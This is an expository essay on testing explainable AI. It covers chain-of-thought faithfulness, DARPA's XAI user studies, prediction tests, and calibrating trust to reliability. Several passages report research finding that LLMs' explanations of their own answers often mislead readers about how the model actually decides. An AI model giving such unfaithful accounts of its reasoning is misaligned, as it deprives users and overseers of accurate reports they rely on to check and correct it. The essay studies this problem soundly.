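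The evidence supports using a chain of thought to find possible influences on a decision, but not to rule them out. If the reasoning mentions the manager's note, the bank has good grounds to investigate, but if it doesn't, the bank has learned very little and should change the input to find out whether the note affected the decision. Chains of thought are still worth reading because doing so takes little effort and needs no special training. But many products show users only a summary, which may omit something in the full text. A bank also shouldn't copy an LLM's stated reasons into a rejection letter without testing them, since the applicant has a right to know the procedure that was actually used.

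### Giving up on explaining black boxes

Some researchers think the effort to explain black boxes to their users should stop. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that it faces a paradox: deep explanations of a neural network are faithful but too complicated for users, while simple ones leave out so much that they give a false sense of understanding. They add that a decade of work has mostly helped developers find bugs, even though DARPA's programme was meant for end users.

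They would rather have experts verify what a system does. Trials showed that acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain, so doctors have safely prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how it works. Similarly, specialists could test an AI system against known facts and real outcomes, then certify it for particular uses. Research into the inner workings of models would continue, but mainly for scientists and developers.

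The paradox is less strict than it sounds. Afroogh and colleagues exclude readable models, such as the stroke list, from their criticism. They also define the explanation of a black box as a second model that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and this definition already includes part of their conclusion. An explanation can also be simple and true within limits, as the multiplication example was for changes to a single input. In practice, though, users seldom learn what those limits are, and the critics are right about this for most of the methods in use.

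Verification helps some people more than others. The operator of an autonomous vehicle could benefit from a certificate listing the terrain and weather in which the vehicle passed its tests. The Amidar agent would have failed such tests early. But a certificate covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and an analyst still has to decide about each flag on the screen. Verification helps a rejected applicant even less. Even if a bank proves that its model is right 95% of the time, the applicant will still want to know whether this refusal is a mistake.

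## Testing what people have understood

A reader can misunderstand a model even when the explanation is faithful. For example, a nurse who skims the stroke model's rule list may conclude that anyone aged 70 or younger has a 4.6% risk. Checking the explanation by deleting facts or scrambling weights would not reveal this mistake, because those checks don't test what the nurse understood.

Psychologists at IHMC wrote the programme's guide to testing people, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). It distinguishes between a good explanation, a satisfied user and a user with a correct mental model. A loan officer may receive a clear and accurate explanation and be satisfied with it, but still be unable to say which applications the model tends to get wrong.

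### Checklists and satisfaction scales

An expert can judge whether an explanation is good by answering yes or no to each item on a short checklist. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the later journal version of the guide, lists seven items, including whether the explanation has enough detail, helps the reader use the tool and indicates how reliable the tool is. The judges should not be the people who built the system. The checklist does not require users, so a team can discard the worst explanations before paying for an experiment.

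Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After using the system and seeing its explanations, users rate their satisfaction by scoring from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements, for example that the explanation seems complete or is useful for their goals.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale before recommending it. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, most of them researchers, rated each draft statement as essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the later version omits it. Eight volunteers then rated explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. Experts had written good explanations, and the researchers had written deliberately bad ones that were sparse and partly false. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that, with so few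 volunteers, fell just short of statistical significance.

So people can probably tell a decent explanation from a deliberately poor one. Developers face a harder question, since they don't deliberately put bad explanations in their products. The experiment also did not check whether the volunteers who gave high ratings understood cruise control any better.

The two instruments overlap heavily. One item on the experts' checklist is whether the explanation is satisfying, which is surely a judgement for the user. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and distinguish the instruments by who completes them and when.

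### Drawing out the mental model

People can't always say what they know, so psychologists use tasks that bring it out. The table gives a selection from the guide.

| Task | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Describes their reasoning while working with the system | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Looking back | Describes their reasoning afterwards, perhaps while watching a replay | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
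| Drawing a diagram | Sets out the parts of the system and how they are connected | Slow to produce |
| Finding faults | Identifies what is wrong in an explanation | Someone has to plant the faults |
| Comparing with an expert | Lists the strengths and flaws of an explanation, then sees an expert's list | May give only a partial picture |
| Predicting | Says what the system will do with a new case, and why | The result depends on which cases the researcher picks |

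Researchers can score the verbal answers by breaking them into separate claims. An expert's explanation of cruise control contains six, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft and that the control unit uses it to work out the car's speed. A user who mentions three of the six scores 50% for completeness. A careful researcher also counts false claims, which this score ignores, because a user who gives three true claims and four false ones understands less than someone who gives only the three true ones.

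This method works for cruise control because engineers know how cruise control operates. Nobody can write the equivalent six claims for a large neural network, and an expert's account of one may itself be wrong. Asking users to predict the model's output avoids this problem, because the actual output shows whether they were right.

Even so, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one task. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Only a representative group of 10 to 12 participants needs to do the slow tasks to check whether people with good mental models also perform well. If they do, later studies can measure performance alone.

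### Why people feel satisfied without understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, and then write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after writing. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material may strengthen this illusion in AI users.

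The same drop occurs with explanations of AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which users gave a lower rating after taking a test of their mental model. A developer who had collected ratings only before the test would have seen higher scores but learned less about what users understood. Developers can easily guard against this by asking for the rating both before and after the test.

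People can also be persuaded by something that only has the form of an explanation. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone with five pages to copy ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person claimed to be in a rush, 94% did. When the person said "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed. When the person had twenty pages, this empty reason worked no better than giving none, so people apparently considered the reason more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait. The study measured compliance, not satisfaction, but a test of AI explanations could use a similar design, in which one group receives text that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. If this group is as satisfied as the others, the developer can learn very little from the satisfaction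 scores.

Explanations may even stop people from learning. Hoffman and colleagues note that an explanation can suppress curiosity if it gives users too much detail, makes them feel ignorant or leaves them no way to ask a question. It may therefore be hard to tell whether an officer who asks no questions has understood the explanation or just stopped asking.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether people's ratings of explanations reflect how well the explanations help them understand a model. People predicted the outputs of text and tabular classifiers with and without several kinds of explanation, including LIME, and rated the explanations. The ratings did not predict which explanations helped. Satisfaction still matters in a product, since users who hate an explanation will stop reading it, but measuring satisfaction can't replace testing what users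 understand.

### How to run a prediction test

Gunning and Aha (2019) set out four experimental conditions for the programme, which allow a team to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the system.

| Condition | What the user gets | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The explainable system with its explanations switched off | Whether the explanations add anything |
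| Full explanation | An explanation with every output | |
| Partial explanation | Explanations with some features removed | Which features do the work |
| Unexplainable baseline | A leading system of the ordinary, opaque kind | Whether making the system explainable cost anything |

If a team has made its classifier less accurate in order to explain it, the test needs a baseline group that uses the opaque system the team could have bought. Users of the team's classifier may do better with the explanations than without them, and still do worse than the baseline group.

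For the analyst's video classifier, the test could go like this:

1. The researchers assign analysts to the conditions at random.
2. Each analyst works through a set of practice clips and sees the classifier's outputs, with whatever explanations the condition allows.
3. The analyst then gets new clips, without the outputs. Old clips would only test memory.
4. For each new clip, the analyst says what it shows, then what the classifier will say it shows, how confident they are in that prediction, and why.
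5. The researchers compare the predictions with the classifier's outputs, and count the clips it got right separately from the clips it got wrong.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it the scores can be misleading. Suppose there are 20 new clips, each showing loading or no loading, and the classifier is right about 16. An analyst who can see what the trucks are doing, and assumes the classifier will label every clip correctly, will predict its output on those 16 and score 80% without knowing anything about the classifier.

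| Analyst | Right on the 16 correct outputs | Right on the 4 errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the clips show, but not how the classifier works | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Has learned roughly where the classifier fails | 14 | 3 | 17 |

The totals differ by one clip. Almost all the information is in the four errors, but four are too few to rely on. With two possible outputs, someone who tosses a coin has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right, but only about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20. The researchers should therefore choose test clips that include many more errors than a random sample would. They also need to tell the analysts this, or the analysts may conclude that the classifier is far worse than it is.

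### What people predict when nobody explains

People assume that an AI will label a picture as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) at Rutgers University showed this in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* by asking people which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier would give to a photograph. They chose twice as many errors as correct outputs, so anyone who knew every right answer and assumed that the classifier would give it would have scored 33%.

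The explanations consisted of four example pictures, two from each category, and heat maps. The team chose the examples by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats explaining as teaching. A program simulates a learner, gives it a set of examples *D*, and checks whether the learner then reaches the classifier's answer, Θ. The probability of choosing a set is

P(*D* | Θ) ∝ P_learner(Θ | *D*) × P(*D*)

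The first factor on the right is the probability that the learner reaches that answer after seeing the examples, and the second can favour certain kinds of set, such as small ones. So if the classifier has called a barn a flagpole, the method looks for pictures that would lead a learner to make the same mistake.

The table compares 76 people who saw no explanations with 66 who saw both the examples and the heat maps. The last row is recalculated by applying the same two success rates to a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

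| Correct predictions | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85% | 79% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 33% | 44% |
| Overall, as tested | 50% | 55% |
| Overall, with a classifier that is right 80% of the time | 75% | 72% |

The explanations made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but slightly worse at predicting its correct outputs. Because the experiment included many errors, their overall score rose. On these figures, the score improves only if the classifier is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. With a more typical share of errors, the same people would have appeared to understand the classifier less well after the explanations. A single percentage for "understanding" therefore means little unless its author also states how many errors the test contained.

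For DARPA's users, foreseeing errors is probably worth the trade-off, because an operator who expects a failure can prevent it. The improvement was still modest. With two labels to choose from, 44% is below chance, so most people still expected the right answer despite seeing the evidence. Heat maps helped people to spot errors in familiar categories, where they could see that the classifier was using the wrong part of the image. The example pictures helped more with correct outputs in unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of terrier.

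Turek lists a similar lesson from the programme's user studies overall: explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable for unusual cases.

### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Rutgers then worked with GE Healthcare on a medical version. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of a neural network for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Seven radiology residents from hospitals in London and New York took part, along with one medical student.

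To choose the examples, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of four X-rays. Each set contained one collapsed lung and one healthy lung that the network had classified correctly, and one of each that it had misclassified, so the doctors always saw two of its mistakes. The researchers trained a simulated learner on each set and kept the sets that made it almost certain to give the network's answer for the X-ray being explained.

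In each of eight trials, a doctor diagnosed a new X-ray, studied the four examples with their heat maps, then saw the heat map for the new X-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis. The network had diagnosed four of the eight X-rays correctly and four incorrectly. A doctor who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the network agreed would therefore have made four correct predictions. On average the participants made six, and nobody made fewer than five. The network's actual diagnoses also helped to explain the participants' predictions after the researchers controlled for each doctor's own diagnosis, so the participants were not merely repeating their own diagnoses.

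Eight people made 64 predictions in total, which is a small basis for any claim about radiologists. Every prediction trial included an explanation, so the results don't show how much the explanations added. The heat map displayed the network's pixel-by-pixel estimates of where a lung had collapsed, and the system computes its final answer from those estimates. So a doctor who saw a bright patch could have predicted "collapsed lung" without learning anything about how the network reads X-rays. This might explain why the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers more accurately than the condition itself, a result that Turek highlights.

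A map like that may be useful at work, where a doctor already has the network's output and wants to know where it came from. The participants were more willing to approve the network for cases it got right than for cases it got wrong. But a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists can foresee the network's mistakes should hide the map for the new X-ray and see how many of the six correct predictions they still make.

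### No clear winner at Oregon State

People predicting what an autonomous agent will do often can't rely on guessing the obvious right move, because there isn't one. The Oregon State team built a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank sits between four quadrants and repeatedly decides which one to attack. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how 124 people without training in AI tried to understand the agent. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from its options, and the fourth saw both maps and bars.

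Each session lasted two hours. After a tutorial, the participants predicted what the agent would do in each of 14 decisions, then saw its decision and any explanation. At the end they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a set marking scheme.

Only the group given both kinds of explanation did significantly better on the written descriptions than the group given none. The reward bars helped more than the saliency maps on the predictions, but results in every group varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. A team using only the written descriptions would have made a different recommendation from a team using only the predictions.

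Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built a new agent, for a game based on StarCraft II, that predicts what will happen next and searches through possible sequences of moves. Explanations could then show part of this search. The eleven participants who saw the search made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the eleven who saw explanations without it made 20. People were using what they saw, though more remarks do not necessarily mean more accurate beliefs.

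The team then gave some participants a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the US Army's after-action review. These participants predicted what should happen, watched, described what did happen and why, and said what they would change. Other participants had the same explanations but no procedure. Both groups looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. The procedure group reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the other group. The procedure group also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of the problems they reported was correct.

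Both groups saw the same explanations, but asking people to commit to a prediction and then explain what happened made a marked difference. Improving the display is therefore not the only way to help people understand a model. A bank could use this exercise when training loan officers, at almost no cost.

### Players who would not believe the explanation

Charles River Analytics ran its final study with StarCraft II players. Each player defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The helper was good in some situations and harmful in others, so players had a strong reason to learn when to use it.

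The researchers made the helper fail on purpose. Under one hidden rule, it walked towards the enemy without attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of soldiers remaining. Overall, it performed poorly in about a third of the attacks. Because the researchers had written the failures themselves, they could check each player's mental model against the true answer, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

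The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, including its ordinary computer opponents, and already had firm ideas about how a game AI behaves. Druce and colleagues call the resulting mental models "impressively wrong". Some players saw a few failures, declared the AI terrible and did not want to use it again. Others described it as a person who got overwhelmed or was scared of the big enemies. Players sometimes credited the AI with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking the nearest enemy.

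A few players understood a correct explanation but rejected it as senseless because no human would fail that way. They could have passed a comprehension test by reciting the explanation in an interview. A prediction test would have revealed that they rejected it, because they would not have expected the AI to do what the explanation implied.

The researchers helped correct the players' beliefs by telling them in advance what the AI could and could not do, leading them through the interface, and having them read explanations aloud and reflect on what they meant. Showing players stark contrasts between the AI playing well and playing badly also helped. Players' mental models and scores improved after the explanations but showed no significant improvement before them. Some players learned to work around a fault. If the AI failed whenever an enemy stood in a certain quadrant, they used their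 own soldiers to lure the enemy out.

Every player encountered the AI first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of the gain. The planted rules were also simpler than most natural faults. An earlier version of the study had failed because the game and the AI were too complicated to explain in the hour or so that each user had. Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may do better in a team than a stronger but unpredictable one.

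### What became of the evaluation plan

By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, a large number by the standards of the field. But a researcher guided only about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 (85%) worked through it unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Online workers are also very different from DARPA's intelligence analyst.

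DARPA dropped the common test problems in its original plan because it expected to learn more from a variety of approaches in many different fields. As a result, nobody could rank the approaches. For example, Rutgers tested its examples on X-rays and Oregon State tested its reward bars on a tank game, and no statistical analysis of those results can establish which would serve an analyst better.

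IHMC also didn't deliver its computational model for predicting how well an explanation would work, a goal the programme's leaders later judged "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead delivered descriptive models, which set out the steps from explanation to performance but can't calculate the outcome. A working computational model would have let developers test explanations on a computer instead of recruiting people each time, as they still have to.

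With no common problems to use, the evaluators turned to judging the experiments. Eric Vorm and his colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an explanation scoring system, which rates the design of a user study. It covers the task, field, explanations, interface, participants, hypothesis, and how the researchers collect and analyse their data. A well-designed study can therefore score highly even if it shows that an explanation is useless. It is sensible to reward good study design, but a high score does not give a buyer evidence that a system is understandable.

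Turek adds that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. Turek also notes that measures can change over time, so a result from the first morning may not hold a month later.

### How seldom researchers test on people

Outside the programme, testing of any kind is rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory identified 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate the method. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people.

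The search probably missed some studies that describe their participants in unusual words. Many of the papers also present tools for developers or purely mathematical results, with no claim to help end users. But the true share could be several times higher and still be very small. In 2019, DARPA's psychologists asked researchers to report their participants, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do, but most papers have no study with participants to report.

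When researchers do study people, they often ask for opinions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies of search engines, recommenders and similar systems. It cites an earlier review in which the questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A user can give a system the highest rating on all five and still be unable to predict any of its errors.

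There is also no standard test of understanding. Nine years after DARPA's call, researchers met for a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work on shared metrics and reusable experiment designs, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus*.

### Predicting a language model

The prediction test also applies to LLMs that explain their own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues describe a model that is asked whether eagles can fly. It answers yes and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it sounded sensible.

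Chen and colleagues used this idea to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual questions and on judging which of two texts was better. The models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate ones. Developers commonly train LLMs to produce text that people approve of. If people tend to approve of plausible explanations, this training will not necessarily make explanations more informative, and may well make uninformative ones harder to recognise.

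In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read an LLM's answer and explanation, then estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Newer models may give better explanations of their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues tested 18 recent LLMs on questions about health, business and ethics. Predictors given a model's explanation of one answer were better at predicting its answers to altered versions of the question, although between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading. The predictors were also language models, which read every word. Only an experiment with loan officers can show whether a loan officer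 with five minutes would benefit as much.

Such experiments are becoming harder to run, because better models make fewer mistakes. To find 20 errors by a model that is right 98% of the time, a researcher has to check about 1,000 answers. An LLM may also give different answers to the same question, so the researcher has to ask each question several times and score people's predictions against the most common answer. When the answers are evenly split, the best a user can do is know that no answer is more likely than the others.

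## Testing whether trust matches reliability

People may follow a machine even after seeing it make mistakes. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 followed the robot when it offered to lead them out, including the half who had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

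Trust is useful only where the system works. A developer who only wanted people to trust the robot more would have had nothing left to improve, and a better logo can raise a trust score just as a better system can. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, use the term "trust enforcement" for showing people selected facts to make them trust a system. They contrast it with "trust empowerment", which means giving people everything relevant and letting them decide, even if they decide against the system. DARPA's goal of appropriate trust requires trust empowerment, so a test has to allow for the possibility that trust should fall.

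### How people come to trust a machine

The most influential account of appropriate trust, Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), predates DARPA's programme by more than a decade. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust doesn't matter when nothing can go wrong, and it matters less to people who understand a machine completely, because they can work out what it will do. Trust guides how much people rely on a machine when it is too complex for that, as a neural network normally is for the analysts who work with it.

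Misuse is relying on automation in conditions it was not built for, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. An operator who sends an automated vehicle out in fog it was not built to handle is misusing it, while keeping it in the garage on a clear day may be disuse. A campaign to increase trust reduces disuse but risks more misuse.

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit a system well or badly. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose a loan model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and an officer expects 85% accuracy for both. The officer's trust may be about right on average, but it has no resolution, so it doesn't help the officer decide which applications to check. Specificity is whether trust applies to a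 particular function or moment, or to the machine as a whole.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what can happen when trust lacks specificity. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The equipment began estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by that estimate for more than a day, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. The officers had good reason to trust the system in general, but they needed to notice that it was no longer reliable that day.

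The basis of people's trust also matters. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly concern process, but people may care more about purpose. Atf and Lewis describe a tool in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Users appreciated the detailed account of how it calculated the footprints, but trusted it largely because they believed researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

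People can judge any of these by three routes, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies to explanations. On the analytic route, they understand the reasoning. On the analogical route, they recognise a familiar pattern, so a system that talks "like a pilot" gets some of the trust people give to pilots, whatever it is talking about. On the affective route, they trust what feels good and safe. Only the analytic route depends on the content of the explanation, and it is the slowest, so it is the one a busy officer is most likely to skip.

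### When trust is warranted

Trust can match a system's reliability by luck. Two loan officers might both correctly expect a model to be right 80% of the time, one because she checked its scores against 40 old applications and the other because he read the supplier's brochure. If the bank replaced the model with one that was right 60% of the time, the first officer would find out by repeating her check, while the second would still expect 80%.

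Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg based a definition on this difference in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In their account, a person trusts a system to keep a particular "contract", such as flagging most loading activity in daylight, and accepts some risk that it will not. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would also change the trust. By this definition, the second officer's trust is unwarranted even though the number is correct.

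Warranted trust is intrinsic if people can follow the system's reasoning and find it similar to reasoning they consider sound. It is extrinsic if it comes from evidence about results, such as a test record or a competent inspector's verdict. A rejected applicant can usually have only extrinsic trust in a scoring model.

The definition suggests an experiment in which a team makes two versions of a system, one deliberately worse, gives both the same interface and type of explanation, and assigns users to them at random. In an invented example, users' average trust with one interface is 5.8 out of 7 for the better version and 5.7 for the worse one, while with another interface the averages are 5.6 and 3.9. The second interface is better because its users can tell when the system is worse, though a team that only wanted trust would choose the first, which produces more trust overall.

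This test is not enough on its own, because users' trust may fall when a model becomes less accurate, but by far too little. Their trust is then partly warranted but still badly calibrated. A team therefore needs to know both whether trust changes with reliability and whether the resulting level of trust matches the model's reliability.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the word "trust" should not be applied to AI. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that we can feel betrayed by someone we trusted, but only disappointed by something we relied on. For example, an alarm clock that fails to ring has not betrayed its owner. Mark Ryan applies this distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), arguing that an AI system lacks what is essential to trust because it has no feelings towards its users and cannot be held responsible. People can still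 predict its behaviour and depend on it, but Ryan calls this reliance. *No One Should Trust AI* (Joanna Bryson, 2018) makes the more political argument that talk of trusting machines distracts from the people and companies who ought to answer for them.

Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh reply in *What Is It Like to Trust a Rock?* (2022) that trust should be understood by what it does for the person who trusts. Atf and Lewis summarise trust in this sense as a decision to rely on something that one cannot fully understand, predict or control, especially when there is a risk. A climber who puts her weight on a doubtful rock makes such a decision, although the rock has no intentions. Lee and See give a more practical reason to keep the word. People respond to technology socially, and the attitude they form affects whether they rely on it, so researchers would still have to measure that attitude even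 if they stopped calling it trust.

Ryan and Bryson are right about responsibility. A bank that asks applicants to "trust the model" invites them to direct their complaints at the model, when it should tell them who will correct a mistake. But the dispute matters little for testing, because someone who dislikes the word "trust" can read it as a person's expectation that the system will do its job, and ask whether that expectation is accurate.

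### What questionnaires and behaviour can show

Researchers usually measure trust by asking users about it. The guide by DARPA's psychologists includes a short scale on which users rate their agreement with statements, for example that the system is reliable or that they are wary of it. Questionnaires are cheap and can reveal doubts in people who have to use the system. Other researchers have measured sweating or eye movements, or recorded whether people used the machine. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites a review that found little convergence among such measures, so two studies of "trust" may not have measured the same thing.

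Trust scores and accuracy are also measured in different units, which makes them hard to compare directly. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance, but a trust score of 5.2 out of 7 cannot correspond exactly to an accuracy of 80%. Researchers can instead ask users how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right, or check whether the trust score changes when accuracy does.

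Gor, Sung and colleagues, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, separate two decisions that show how people act on their trust and that often go by the same name. A person may delegate a task without seeing the system's answer, or may decide whether to adopt an answer after seeing it. The vehicle's operator mostly delegates, while the analyst decides whether to adopt answers. Someone who is good at judging individual answers may have little idea which tasks to hand over, so results from an experiment on one decision do not necessarily apply to the other.

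In studies of health care, changes in attitudes and behaviour seldom appear together. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies. In 28 of them, staff reported more trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, and 11 found a positive change in observable behaviour. The review also defines positive change rather generously, counting appropriate reliance, higher acceptance rates, fewer overrides and fewer second opinions. The last three are improvements only if the system's advice is good, because a second opinion may save a patient from bad advice.

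### Counting correct and incorrect advice separately

An invented example shows what an acceptance rate can leave out. Three people each decide 100 cases by choosing between two options. A system recommends one option in each case and is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two options, a person who rejects the advice is right exactly when the advice is wrong.

| | User A | User B | User C |
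|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 80 | 80 | 76 | 65 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Total followed | 100 | 81 | 81 |
| Rate for correct advice | 100% | 95% | 81% |
| Rate for wrong advice | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| Right answers | 80 | 91 | 69 |

B gets 91 answers right by following 76 correct recommendations and rejecting 15 wrong ones. C gets 69 right by following 65 correct recommendations and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Both followed the system 81 times, almost exactly as often as it was right, so counting only how often they followed it makes both look almost perfectly calibrated. But C followed correct and wrong advice at nearly the same rate, and would have done about as well by following 81 recommendations chosen at random. C would have scored higher by following every recommendation, as A did.

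The gap between the two rates, 70 percentage points for B and about 1 for C, measures how well people tell good advice from bad. As in a prediction test, the result is unreliable if there are few errors. With only 20 wrong recommendations, B's observed rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%.

B may also never have looked at the advice. An expert working alone would agree with most correct recommendations and few wrong ones just by knowing the answers. To rule this out, researchers record each person's answer before and after the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates calculated from these answers: how often people switch to the system's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

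Suppose B's first answer was wrong in 20 of the 80 cases with correct advice, and B switched to the correct answer in 16 of those 20, or 80%. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, B's first answer was right in 16, and B kept it in 15 of those 16, or 94%. B evidently used the advice, and was somewhat better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. The drawback of this test is that asking people to answer first makes them think about the case more than they might at work.

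The National Academies cite an experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) that shows the value of measuring correct acceptance and correct rejection separately. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. When the agent also gave its reasoning, correct acceptance of its plans rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct acceptance by a further 2% and correct rejection by 14%. A single acceptance rate would have shown little of this improvement, because participants accepted more good plans but fewer bad ones.

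Outside experiments, the bank may need years to find out which recommendations were wrong. It can test officers on old applications whose outcomes it knows, or mix a few of these into their normal work. It should not run these tests on live applications, because the applicants have not agreed to let bad advice affect their cases for the sake of a measurement.

### What ninety studies found

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for studies of explainability and trust published between 2017 and 2024, and kept 90 of the 1,305 results. Most of these studies measured trust with surveys. Across the pooled studies, the correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the text of the paper), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The abstract calls this "moderate", but on the scale Atf and Lewis use, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak. Squaring the correlation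 shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, about 95% of the true correlations lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.37, assuming they follow a bell curve. Explainability was therefore almost unrelated to trust in some settings and moderately related in others, so the average is a poor predictor of the correlation for any new system.

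Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations work as DARPA intended. People who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it explainable, so the explanations may not have caused the trust. More importantly, the calculation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved trust. An explanation that raised trust in good and bad systems alike could produce the same correlation as one that raised it only in good systems. An explanation that correctly warned people off a bad system would reduce the correlation. Atf and Lewis quote a related point by Rudin and colleagues, that interpretable models may create distrust because they only let users "discern whether to trust them".

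### Explanations that raise trust without earning it

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), by Malin Eiband and colleagues, borrowed its idea from the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations, and one saw text that looked like an explanation but contained no information. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones, but with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

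Empty explanations do not always work. In the same year, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues showed people an image classifier that highlighted the parts of a picture it had supposedly used. When the highlights made no sense to them, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although they had seen how often it was right. So people do react to the content of an explanation, at least when it clashes with what they can see. However, they were reacting to whether the highlights looked sensible, which is separate from the classifier's accuracy.

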